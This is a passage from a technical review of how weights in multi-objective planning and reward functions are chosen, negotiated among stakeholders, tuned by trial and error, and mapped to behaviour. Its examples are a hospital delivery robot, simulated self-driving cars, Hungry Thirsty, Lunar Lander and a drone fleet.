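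The agreement check compares rankings of attributes, which can differ even when people want the same plan. For the operations manager and the safety officer, W is about 0.19 if tied attributes share their average rank, so the software would prompt them to negotiate, although both prefer route N. The check can also miss a dispute over the plan. Weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 rank the attributes in the same order as weights of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, so W is 1, but on the small map the first set selects route B and the second selects route A.

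Limits can't be averaged, so the software handles them separately. If one person demands at least 2 metres per second and another at least 3, it keeps the stricter limit. If one demands at least 2 and another at most 1, it displays the reason for each limit, and the parties can withdraw a limit, negotiate, or leave the decision to the person with more authority over that attribute.

Wohlrab and Garlan tested the tool with 14 people from academia, including six PhD students and four faculty members, in sessions that averaged 64 minutes. Each participant thought aloud while playing the end user of a robot such as a vacuum cleaner, and a researcher answered in the chat as another stakeholder. The end user needed a speed of at least 2 metres per second to meet deadlines, but the safety expert wanted at most 1 because experiments had shown higher speeds to be unsafe.

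Most participants started negotiating in the chat. Some gave way to the safety expert, while others kept their own limit and deleted the expert's, one of whom accepted "a little [safety] risk". The software allowed the deletions because the end user had the highest authority over speed. The expert had authority over safety, but the software filed the limit under speed. A team that assigns authority by attribute therefore needs to check which attribute each limit is meant to protect.

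Participants found it hard to tell from the charts whether a group's preferences agreed, and they valued the suggested changes. Of those asked, 92% thought the tool could be useful in real projects, though 40% said it wasn't easy to use. The study gives reasonable evidence that people can follow the process, but little evidence about real disputes, because the participants were playing a role and the researcher running the sessions had helped build the tool. Wohlrab and Garlan expect real stakeholders to insist more on their positions. The study also didn't test whether the resulting weights made a robot behave as people wanted.

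How much authority each person should have is also disputed. Forman and Peniwati discuss rating members on expertise and experience, then ask who would supply the ratings. If members rate one another, the group has to decide how much each rating counts. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to give every member equal influence.

### Bargaining and voting over plans

Stakeholders can also keep their separate weights and agree on a plan. In the second building, route X scores (1, 0) for speed and safety, Y scores (0, 1) and Z scores (0.4, 0.4). The manager now gives speed a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, and the safety officer does the reverse. X is worth 0.9 to the manager and 0.1 to the officer, Y is worth 0.1 to the manager and 0.9 to the officer, and Z is worth 0.4 to both.

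| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two totals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | X or Y |
| Lower of the two totals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Z |
| Product of the two gains | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 | Z |

The second rule favours whoever is worst off. The third, John Nash's bargaining rule, multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. Both rules select Z, which a weighted sum would never select, whatever weights the manager and the officer agreed on. Both people would still do better on average by alternating between X and Y.

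The worst-off rule assumes that 0.4 means as much to the manager as to the officer, which is hard to verify. Nash's rule avoids that comparison, because doubling all of one person's numbers doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But its result depends on what happens if talks fail. The table assumes that the robot then stays parked, which is worth nothing to either person. Suppose instead that porters could do the deliveries in a way worth 0.35 to the manager and still nothing to the officer. The rule multiplies each person's gain over that fallback, so the product would be 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 for X and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for Z. It would select X, which is better for the manager, because the manager now needs the agreement less.

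Voting needs only rankings, but it ignores how strongly people feel, so two people with slight preferences can outvote a third with a strong one. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three routes score (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 1), and each of three voters cares about a different attribute. The second route beats the first by two votes to one, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014) recall Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of merging rankings can meet five plausible requirements at once, and Keeney's later finding that utilities can be merged consistently under very similar requirements. Voting doesn't remove the reward for dishonesty either. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, every voting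 rule that doesn't use chance or let one voter decide the result sometimes rewards a false ballot.

### Learning from teachers who disagree

A learning system can also keep people's preferences separate during training. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots from the choices of several "teachers", each with different weights. Each teacher repeatedly compares two short clips and chooses the better behaviour. LEMUR learns a separate reward function for each teacher, then trains six policies that give the teachers different amounts of influence.

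The researchers compared LEMUR with pooling all the answers into one reward function and with training one policy on the average of the separate ones. Both alternatives made little progress on four simulated tasks, including running and drawer closing. The comparison gave LEMUR an advantage, because each teacher's score came from whichever of its six policies served that teacher best. One teacher's score might come from a fast runner and the other's from a slow one, while each simpler method had a single policy to serve both teachers.

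The same scoring affects the results on growing conflict between teachers. On the running task, Adikari and colleagues moved the two teachers' weights from 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 to 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9. LEMUR kept more than 90% of the return of a version trained on the teachers' true utilities, with random behaviour counted as zero. On a hopping task, it reached 81–87% of that version's return at the standard level of conflict and 86–97% at a higher level. The method therefore still learns what each teacher wants when they disagree strongly, but these figures don't show that one policy can satisfy both.

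A better test of compromise scored each policy on its own, by a rule that gives two-thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher. On the running task, the best of LEMUR's six policies scored 4,886, against 3,313 for a rival method that also trained six. Most of the teachers were programs, but in one small trial they were two of the researchers. Each gave 200 answers in under half an hour, one favouring speed and the other calm movement, and LEMUR learned gaits that combined the two.

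The researchers also tried averaging the parameters of two neural networks after each had been trained by a different teacher. The network halfway between them scored about 820 by the first teacher's standard and 498 by the second's. Networks much closer to either original scored roughly 2,300 to 2,400 by the first standard and 1,500 by the second. Averaging stakeholders' weights is therefore very different from averaging the parameters of trained networks.

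### When to negotiate over weights and when over plans

Before stakeholders negotiate, designers can run the planner once with each person's weights. If every run selects the same plan, as with N, the disagreement doesn't affect that task. If the runs select different plans, but only a few, stakeholders should usually negotiate over the plans, which they can inspect and which may include compromises like Z. *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* describes an eight-step procedure of this kind, in which stakeholders state their preferences, then evaluate, negotiate and agree on alternatives. LEMUR's six policies lead to the same kind of discussion, because a hospital with one robot has to pick one policy.

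A robot may plan a new trip every few minutes, and its stakeholders can't meet each time, so they need to agree on weights or some other standing rule. They can still argue about specific plans while they work out that rule. Wohlrab and Garlan suggest extending their tool to show how the robot's path would change if someone changed a preference. The manager and the nurse could then try proposed weights on a dozen typical maps and object to particular routes. They should include maps that neither of them has a stake in, because weights that someone exaggerated to win one dispute are likely to produce odd routes on those maps.

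## Tuning weights by trial and error

Most practitioners set weights by trial and error, without working out in advance what the weights will do. They guess some numbers, run the planner or train the system, watch the result, then change a number and repeat until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

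Suppose the hospital manager tries it on the original small map, with the worst-cost scale, and wants the robot to take route A, the quick one through the occupied locations. Equal weights produce route B. The manager raises the weight on time to 0.5 and then 0.6, splitting the rest evenly each time, but the robot still takes B. At 0.7 it switches to A, by 0.178 to 0.15, and the manager stops.

The manager has also increased the collision risk the robot will accept to save distance. At equal weights, it would accept half a unit of expected collision cost to save one unit of distance. With weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, it would accept 2.33 units. Route A is both faster and safer than B on this map, so nobody will notice the change until the robot is given a map where the faster route is more dangerous.

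### Published rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examines 19 papers on training simulated cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. The research teams behind eight of those ten papers described their design process, and all of them had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or attributes by hand until the car drove acceptably.

Knox and colleagues compared two trips that anyone can rank. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score. The function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, pays 1 for every metre of progress, so half a kilometre followed by a crash earns about 501 and a parked car earns 0. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real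 safety standards don't apply.)

The other two functions rank the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues applied their gamble test, with staying parked as the safe default. One function was for a car crossing an intersection. It pays 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. If a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and each trial ends after 20, the totals are:

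- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Setting off and staying put have the same expected reward when the chance of success is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. A car that maximises this reward should therefore go whenever it estimates the risk of a crash at less than 16.5%. Without the time penalty, which is small compared with the collision penalty, that threshold would be 9.1%.

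At the 16.5% threshold, the car would crash about once every 110 metres. Under the strictest of the nine functions, a car that crashes about once a kilometre would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that such a car would crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

One reason for such low collision penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes often, and a heavy penalty may teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Tuning by trial and error gives designers no reason to raise the penalty that far, because they stop when the car drives acceptably in the simulator.

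Thirteen of the 19 papers use reward shaping, which rewards ways of driving as well as results. It can speed up learning but can also rule out better behaviour. One team that rewarded a racing car for staying in the centre of the track acknowledged that this prevented it from taking the best line. Similarly, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

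Trial and error catches some faults. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that tuning had already removed them. They also think it reasonable to change a reward function when watching the system changes the designer's mind about what the task requires.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found much the same habits. Most of the driving papers it covers simply add up their reward terms, others tune weights by hand, and nine leave out passengers' comfort. The only general method it found for checking a reward function was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

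### Weights that suit only one learner

People who adjust weights while watching one learning program may choose weights that suit only that program. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, a statistical term for when a model fits the data used to build it but fails on new data.

They tested for it with Hungry Thirsty, a game on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent, the learning program, can move, eat or drink on each of 200 steps. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. The aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, expresses the aim exactly.

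Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the functions by how many hunger-free steps the agents had during training. They then changed either the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, or the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, and ranked the functions again. The correlation between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. In 1,000 further runs with one of the functions, agents averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 hunger-free steps at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

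Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written functions, and the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The two algorithms that agreed most both did best with the plain reward for not being hungry.

Chance explains some of this disorder, since each ranking is based on ten runs per function. Counting hunger-free steps during training also mixes how fast the agent learns with how well it behaves in the end. A planner that calculates the best policy exactly would avoid much of the problem, but someone would still have to choose the right four numbers.

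### What thirty experts wrote

That was hard even for people who knew the field. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, over half of them doctoral students, work for an hour each on Hungry Thirsty, which has a grid of at most 36 squares. The participants could change the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and they tried about four reward functions each. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each participant's submitted function, to rule out failures caused by the learning algorithm. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did with food and water in opposite corners.

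Many had also overfitted. Of the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's rejected function scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms, while the submitted one scored about 1,000. By this test, people are rather easily counted as overfitting, because someone who tried five functions had four unsubmitted ones that could each do better with any of the three algorithms, which makes twelve chances.

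The main cause of the faulty functions was a misunderstanding of how the agent uses the numbers. Of the experts, 83% gave each situation a number that matched how good they judged it to be. But the agent maximises the sum of these numbers over all the steps, so a mediocre situation that lasts can be worth more than a good one that is hard to reach.

One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These values are a sensible judgement of the four situations. To keep the sum simple, suppose the agent leaves the water, reaches the food before it gets thirsty, eats for 10 steps and walks back hungry and thirsty.

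| Steps between food and water | Reward for the trip | Reward for drinking at the water instead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 7.9 | 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 |
| 9 | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 |

When the food is near, the agent goes to eat. When the food is far away, the agent does better by staying at the water and drinking for the whole game, always hungry. The sum overstates the value of the long trip, because thirst would usually return before the agent reached the food. Someone who watched only the near layout would see nothing wrong. In both layouts, the plain reward gives 10 for the trip and 0 for staying at the water.

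Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of those who did warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water. Yet the same expert submitted a function that gave a reward of 0.5 for that state. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under that function was to stay hungry but not thirsty.

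### A score for the weights

Trial and error is slow when every new set of weights needs a training run. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a measure that responds at once. Someone who knows the task watches pairs of recorded runs and picks the better one in each pair. Software then adds up the rewards that the proposed weights would give those runs, and checks whether the totals rank each pair the same way. If there are no ties:

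coefficient = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Weights that agree with the person on 80 pairs out of 100 get 0.6.

Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights in Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft that has to land on a pad between two flags. The weights covered changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashes and safe landings. The participants watched 15 of the 148 pairs of clips that one of the researchers had judged, to learn that researcher's preferences. After every adjustment, all of them saw the total reward for each run, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained landers with the final weights.

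| | With the coefficient (6 people) | Without it (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Average workload rating | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Adjustments per person | 44 | 50 |

The differences in landings and workload were statistically significant, but the groups were very small. Without the coefficient, four people's weights never produced a landing on the pad and the fifth person's did so 99% of the time, so one different result would have changed the average a lot.

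The coefficient was lowest for the three people who had submitted a weight that worked directly against the aim, but it was a poor guide for the other eight. Two of the three rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad and one rewarded it for crashing. Their coefficients were between 0.24 and 0.42, and none of their landers reached the pad. One of them could see the low coefficient and submitted the weights anyway. Among the other eight, weights with a coefficient of 0.62 put the lander on the pad every time, while weights with 0.73 did so only 17% of the time. The second set gave a reward of 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, including getting closer to the pad.

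The coefficient can expose a gross mistake in seconds, but it can't replace checking the resulting behaviour, because it covers only the recorded runs and a learner may behave in ways those runs don't include. Muslimani and colleagues also had software fit the weights to the judge's 148 choices. Landers trained with those weights reached the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the landers of people who had seen the coefficient. Landers trained with the simulation's own reward function reached it 100% of the time.

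### Tasks where a rough guess is enough

Some tasks can be learned with a far wider range of weights. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies, most of them for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The reward had a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for the fingertip's distance from its target and, in some versions, a penalty for effort.

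In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. Without an effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100%, although training took twice as long with a weight of 100 as with a weight of 8. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also barely affected the success rate.

Outside these ranges, or with an effort penalty, the arm could fail completely. At a bonus weight of 0.25, the finger approached the right button but usually didn't press it. Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, and above 10 the arm failed the task under three of the four effort measures.

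How much the weights matter depends largely on whether the objectives conflict. A finger has to approach a button to press it, so the same movement earns the bonus and reduces the distance penalty, and the balance between the two hardly matters. Minimising effort conflicts with both, because the least tiring policy is to let the arm hang. Likewise, the weights affect the hospital robot's route on the small map only because limiting intrusiveness conflicts with saving time and avoiding collisions.

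The effect of a weight also depends on whether the system can collect the reward repeatedly. Pressing the right button ends the trial, so the arm gets that bonus only once. In another task, the arm had to follow a moving target and earned the bonus on every step that its finger was inside the target. Bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well in that task, but a weight of 8 made the arm less accurate. Both factors make Hungry Thirsty sensitive to its weights, because the agent has to give up a steady reward at the water to eat.

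A success rate can also make weights look more robust than they are. Under some of the reward functions, the arm pressed the red button with the back of the hand, often after several attempts, which still counted as success. Selder and colleagues wanted movements that looked human, and by that standard the choice of weights mattered more. They recommend leaving out the effort penalty at first and adding it only if the movement is unstable.

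### Why people fail to foresee the result

A weight's effect depends on the scale of the term it multiplies. When researchers add up reward terms without explicit weights, the size of each term acts as its weight, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. In CARLA's reward function, a metre of progress adds 1 and complete damage to the car subtracts 0.00002, if damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues report. Wrecking the car therefore reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress, apart from separate penalties for leaving the lane or driving on the pavement.

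Behaviour also changes in jumps. A manager who stopped at 0.6 might have concluded that the weight on time made no difference. People also struggle to explain a route when several objectives carry weight, even if they can see it.

People find it especially hard to judge small amounts that build up over time. The intersection team also trained cars where something blocked the view, and allowed 60 seconds per trial instead of 20. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the penalty for staying put rises from 1 to 3, and the acceptable risk of a crash rises from 16.5% to 35%. With a limit of more than 202 seconds, even a certain crash would score better than waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem when a car is stuck behind an obstacle and may receive a smaller penalty for hitting it than for waiting. These calculations count every step in full, as Knox and colleagues recommend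 for tasks with a definite end. During training, the intersection team counted each step 1% less than the one before, which keeps the total penalty for waiting below 1. The discount factor and the time limit therefore affect how much risk the car takes, though neither is a weight.

Finally, the system may find options that designers did not think to compare. Knox and colleagues mention learners that travel in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly. When Selder and colleagues rewarded a typing arm only for getting close to the right key, it sometimes tried to press the key from below. Muslimani and colleagues fitted weights to examples of aggressive driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The weight on overtaking rose from 0.5 to 2.7, and the collision penalty almost disappeared. Cars trained on the fitted weights hit other cars and left the track significantly more often than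 cars trained on the default weights, but they did not try to overtake significantly more often or finish in better positions. Collisions could make them spin, and they lost speed whenever they left the track. More test races would reveal more of these side effects, but only for the weights that someone tries.

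## Mapping which weights produce which behaviour

Designers who use a weighted sum don't have to test weights one at a time. They can calculate beforehand which plan wins at every possible setting. For routes A and B on the small map, the whole answer fits on one line. On the worst-cost scale, A's leads on time and collisions have to outweigh B's lead on intrusiveness, so the robot takes A whenever:

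0.147 × time weight + 0.5 × collision weight > intrusiveness weight

### The robot's triangle of weights

Any three weights that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. At each corner one attribute has all the weight, and at the centre each has a third. Routes A and B tie along a straight line across this triangle. The line starts on one edge, where time has 0.872 of the weight and intrusiveness 0.128, and ends on another, where collisions have 0.667 and intrusiveness 0.333. Each point on the line is a critical weight, a setting at which the planner switches from one plan to another.

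Route B wins in the triangle between this line and the intrusiveness corner. Two of its sides cover 0.872 and 0.667 of the edges they lie on, so its area is 0.872 × 0.667, or about 58% of the whole. If the designers instead score the worst route 0 and the best 1 on each attribute, B wins only when intrusiveness has more than half the weight, which is 25% of the triangle. So even before anyone supplies a weight, the choice of scale changes the winner from B to A in a third of all possible settings.

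These shares aren't probabilities, because real stakeholders' weights don't spread evenly over the triangle. They can still show that the robot takes the long way round for most settings on the worst-cost scale, when a manager might have supposed it did so only for people who care about little except privacy.

The triangle also shows where the robot's behaviour switched when the manager tuned it by hand. With the remaining weight split evenly, the switch happens when the weight on time is 0.63.

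### How close the planner is to switching

The safety margin of a setting is its distance from the nearest critical weight. One convenient measure is the smallest amount of weight that someone would have to move from one attribute to another to change the plan. For two plans, it is:

margin = lead in total score / (largest score difference − smallest score difference)

The score differences are the chosen plan's scores minus its rival's, attribute by attribute. At equal weights, B's weighted total is 0.118 higher than A's, and the differences are −0.147 on time, −0.5 on collisions and 1 on intrusiveness. The margin is 0.118 / 1.5 = 0.079, so moving about 8% of the total weight from intrusiveness to collisions would make the robot choose A. With several rivals, the designer takes the smallest margin. The formula assumes that the attribute losing weight starts with at least as much weight as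 the margin, as intrusiveness does here.

The manager's final setting of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a margin of only 0.018. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, changing the reference attribute alone shifted the average middle weight by 0.059. Nobody can measure the manager's priorities precisely enough to rely on a margin of 0.018, so the designers should treat the choice of route as open and ask about the two routes directly.

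When the margin is small, the stated weights are near a critical weight and the two plans have almost the same total, so a manager whose stated weights are right loses very little if the robot takes the wrong one. The patients in the two occupied locations will still notice which route it takes. A wide margin protects only against errors in the weights, not against a missing attribute or a badly chosen scale.

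### Finding every critical weight

A large map has too many plans to compare in pairs, but designers need only those that are best for at least one setting of the weights. Roijers and colleagues define a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains a best one for every setting of the weights in a weighted sum. Their example is a public transport system that has to limit both delays and pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. If planning takes too long to repeat every day, the operator can compute the coverage set once and look up the best policy for each new price. Hayes and colleagues add that the coverage set can be much smaller than the set of all policies that are best for some weights, because it needs only one policy wherever several tie.

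With two attributes, a simple sweep finds the set. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves that two known plans tie at some setting between their weights, and the sweep runs the planner again at that setting. Suppose we add a route D to the small map, 3.7 units long and passing through one semi-private location, and ignore collisions. On the worst-cost scale, D scores 0.075 on time and 0.667 on intrusiveness.

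1. Planning with all the weight on time gives route A. Planning with all of it on intrusiveness gives route B.
2. A and B tie at a time weight of 0.872. Planning there gives D, which scores 0.151 against 0.128 for the other two.
3. D ties with B at 0.816 and with A at 0.903. Planning at these two settings gives nothing new, so the sweep is finished.

Five runs of the planner show that the robot takes B when the time weight is below 0.816, D when it is between 0.816 and 0.903, and A when it is higher. Testing the weight in steps of 0.2 would have missed D.

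The sweep can stop because each route's total changes linearly with the weight. If an undiscovered route beat all the known ones anywhere, its lead would be greatest at an end of the range or where two known routes tie, and the planner has already checked all of those points.

The 2017 version of the same work points out that, with three or more attributes, a new plan need not lie between the two that led to it. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves that the settings at which a given plan is best still form a single region without dents, and that two such regions can meet only along a shared face. Planning at the corners of the regions, and keeping every plan that ties for best there, finds every Pareto-optimal plan that a weighted sum could select. The robot's triangle with routes A and B has five such corners: its own three, and the two ends of the line where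 the routes tie.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a procedure for systems that learn. The program trains a policy for one extreme setting of the weights, lists the corners for the policies it has so far, trains a new policy at one of them, drops any policy that is no longer best for any weights, and repeats until no untested corners remain. To choose the next corner, it combines the existing policies by taking, in each situation, the action with the highest value under any of them, given the new weights. The combination is at least as good as each existing policy, and the program picks the corner where the guaranteed gain is largest. If every training run finds the best policy for its weights, the procedure provably produces a complete coverage set after a finite number of runs.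 If the runs are imperfect, the error in the set has a known bound.

Planners with a full model of the task can also compute the whole set in a single pass. In convex hull value iteration, which Roijers and colleagues describe, the planner stores a set of possible results for each action in each state, instead of the single number an ordinary planner stores. It keeps only the results that are best for at least one choice of weights.

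All of these maps leave out compromises like route Z, which no weighted sum selects. Bachtler proves that when there are two objectives, both positive and both to be minimised, the map contains a close substitute for every Pareto-optimal plan, one that is no higher on one objective and at most twice as high on the other. Twice the expected collisions may still be far too many, so designers who care about such compromises need to search for them separately.

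### What a complete map costs

In the worst case, there are too many critical weights to list. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, study shortest routes where the cost of each segment changes at a constant rate as one number varies, as it does when weight moves from one objective to another. They construct maps with n locations and no crossing segments on which the cost of the best route has n^Ω(log n) separate pieces, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. For three varying numbers, as in the robot's case, they prove that there are at most n^((log n)² + O(log n)) pieces.

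The researchers designed those maps to be difficult, and some practical questions are much easier. Suppose only the penalty for entering an occupied location varies, and it is the same for every such location. *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) recounts a result that applies here, which is that the number of different sets of best routes from one starting point grows at most with the square of the number of locations. When objectives are aligned, the triangle has a single region because one policy is best for all weights, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) notes.

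Many teams sample the weights by running the planner at evenly spaced settings and recording what it does. The number of settings rises steeply with the number of attributes. The times below assume 0.2 seconds per plan, about what Wohlrab's team needed on a laptop for the larger map described later.

| Attributes | Settings in steps of 0.05 | Time at 0.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 4 seconds |
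| 3 | 231 | 46 seconds |
| 5 | 10,626 | 35 minutes |
| 10 | 10,015,005 | 23 days |

Using few weight settings leaves wide gaps between them. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) uses the smallest evenly spaced grid of at least 100 settings for each number of objectives. Beyond 12 objectives, neighbouring settings are more than 0.5 apart, when the greatest possible distance is 1.41. Even with only three attributes, sampling can miss plans. If a plan wins on 1% of the triangle of possible weights, 215 random settings will all miss it about 12% of the time.

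A team that can run the planner only a limited number of times can still find out how much it might be missing. The algorithm in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) starts by giving each attribute all the weight in turn. It then divides the remaining weight settings into neighbourhoods and calculates an upper bound on the regret in each, where regret is how far the best known plan falls short of the true best one. It runs the planner next where that bound is largest, and repeats this until it has used all its runs or the bound reaches zero. A small bound means that any missed plan would improve the total only slightly, though such a plan could still take the robot through different rooms.

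Learning systems can usually only approximate the map from weights to behaviour. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), for example, approximates a coverage set for trucks that trade off safety, time and energy.

### Grouping the plans on a larger map

A manager can't learn much from a list of critical weights when each plan has dozens of moves. Wohlrab and colleagues therefore use standard statistical methods to sort the plans into a few groups and find the decisions that distinguish those groups. Their main example is a building map with 69 locations, 16 of them private and 14 semi-private, and 194 connecting segments, 31 of them at least partly blocked. They assigned the privacy levels and blockages at random.

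The mapping began with a weight sweep. PRISM, a program that computes the best policy for a Markov decision process, planned a route at each of 215 settings of the three weights. Each plan became a row in a table listing its weights, its costs and the move it makes at each location.

Principal component analysis then finds the combinations of numerical columns that differ most between plans. Two combinations accounted for about 75% of the variation. The weight on intrusiveness made the most difference, and plans with a high weight on it had more collisions and longer trips. Plans with a high weight on collisions entered more private and semi-private areas, as the robot often avoided collisions by driving through places that people occupied. A safety officer who asks for fewer collisions in this building is also asking for more intrusion, probably without knowing it.

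Multiple correspondence analysis does a similar job for columns that contain choices, such as "from location 11, go to location 12". It showed which moves tend to occur together.

The researchers next used a clustering algorithm to group similar plans. They chose four groups because that number gave the highest silhouette index, 0.96. The index runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer plans are to their own group than to others. The groups also matched labels the researchers had assigned by hand, with an F1 score of 0.873, where 1 means perfect agreement.

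| Group | Weights | What the plans do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | High on time | Short trips with few collisions, through many occupied areas; usually avoid location 11 |
| Balanced | Slightly raised on time | Short trips, less intrusion, slightly more collisions; usually avoid location 11 |
| Collision-avoidant | High on collisions | Few collisions, much intrusion; often go from location 11 to 12 |
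| Intrusiveness-avoidant | High on intrusiveness | Little intrusion, many collisions; often go from location 11 to 13 |

Locations 11 and 12 are private and 13 is public, so the plans that give privacy the most weight often enter a private location that the fast plans avoid, presumably because it leads to a less intrusive route overall. A manager who judged the robot by that one location would wrongly conclude that it put speed ahead of privacy.

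The last step is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the weights that predicts the robot's move at a chosen location. At location 11, the robot goes to 13 if the collision weight is low and the intrusiveness weight is high. If the intrusiveness weight is low and the time weight is high, it avoids 11. With weights between these settings, it goes to 12. The paper's example is 0.4 for time and 0.3 each for collisions and intrusiveness, so a manager who weights the three almost equally gets a robot that drives through two private locations in a row.

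A decision tree normally compares one weight at a time with a threshold, which makes its rules easy to read but only approximately right. On the small map, the robot always takes B if the intrusiveness weight is above 0.333 and always takes A if it is below 0.128. Between these values, which cover 32% of the triangle, the choice depends on how the remaining weight is split between time and collisions.

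### Late thresholds in a fleet of drones

The same analysis, applied to a simulated drone fleet, produced thresholds that an operator could easily misjudge. The fleet flies through five segments, looking for targets while trying not to be shot down. Flying low helps it find targets but makes it easier to hit. Wohlrab and colleagues planned missions for 200 settings of two weights, one on avoiding destruction and one on not missing targets. They examined a decision in the second segment, where the drones fly at altitude 3 in tight formation with electronic countermeasures on.

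| Weight on avoiding destruction | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.82 | Descend by 2 |
| 0.82 to 0.91 | Fly on at the same altitude |
| 0.91 and above | Climb by 1 |

An operator who raises the weight on survival from 0.5 to 0.8 makes survival four times as important as finding targets, but the fleet still dives. The clustering produced three groups, containing 81.5%, 9.5% and 9% of the plans. The two thresholds divide the weight's range in almost exactly the same proportions.

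### How far to trust the analysis

The three weights are negatively correlated with one another because they sum to 1 and come from an even sweep. This would happen on any map, including one where a single route is best at everything, so the correlation doesn't support Wohlrab and colleagues' inference that stakeholders have to decide what to prioritise. The correlations between weights and costs do reflect the building, and would change if different rooms were private.

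The component analysis also only partly simplified the data. It kept 20 of the 22 numerical columns for the robot as relevant, and the two combinations left about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Most of the simplification came from grouping the 215 plans into four clusters.

The method is fast for problems of this size. Generating the plans took 43 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and producing the plots took another 20. For larger problems, the researchers recommend a coarse sweep followed by finer sampling near the thresholds. They tested systems with at most three attributes. For 24 other published systems, they assessed what data the method would need but did not run it.

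The researchers did not test the method on users. The study shows that the analysis can be run and finds sensible patterns, but it gives no evidence that a manager who sees the results will choose better weights. The researchers say that untrained people may find the plots hard to understand, and a hospital would need to present the findings in another form.

### Near-equal scores, opposite behaviour

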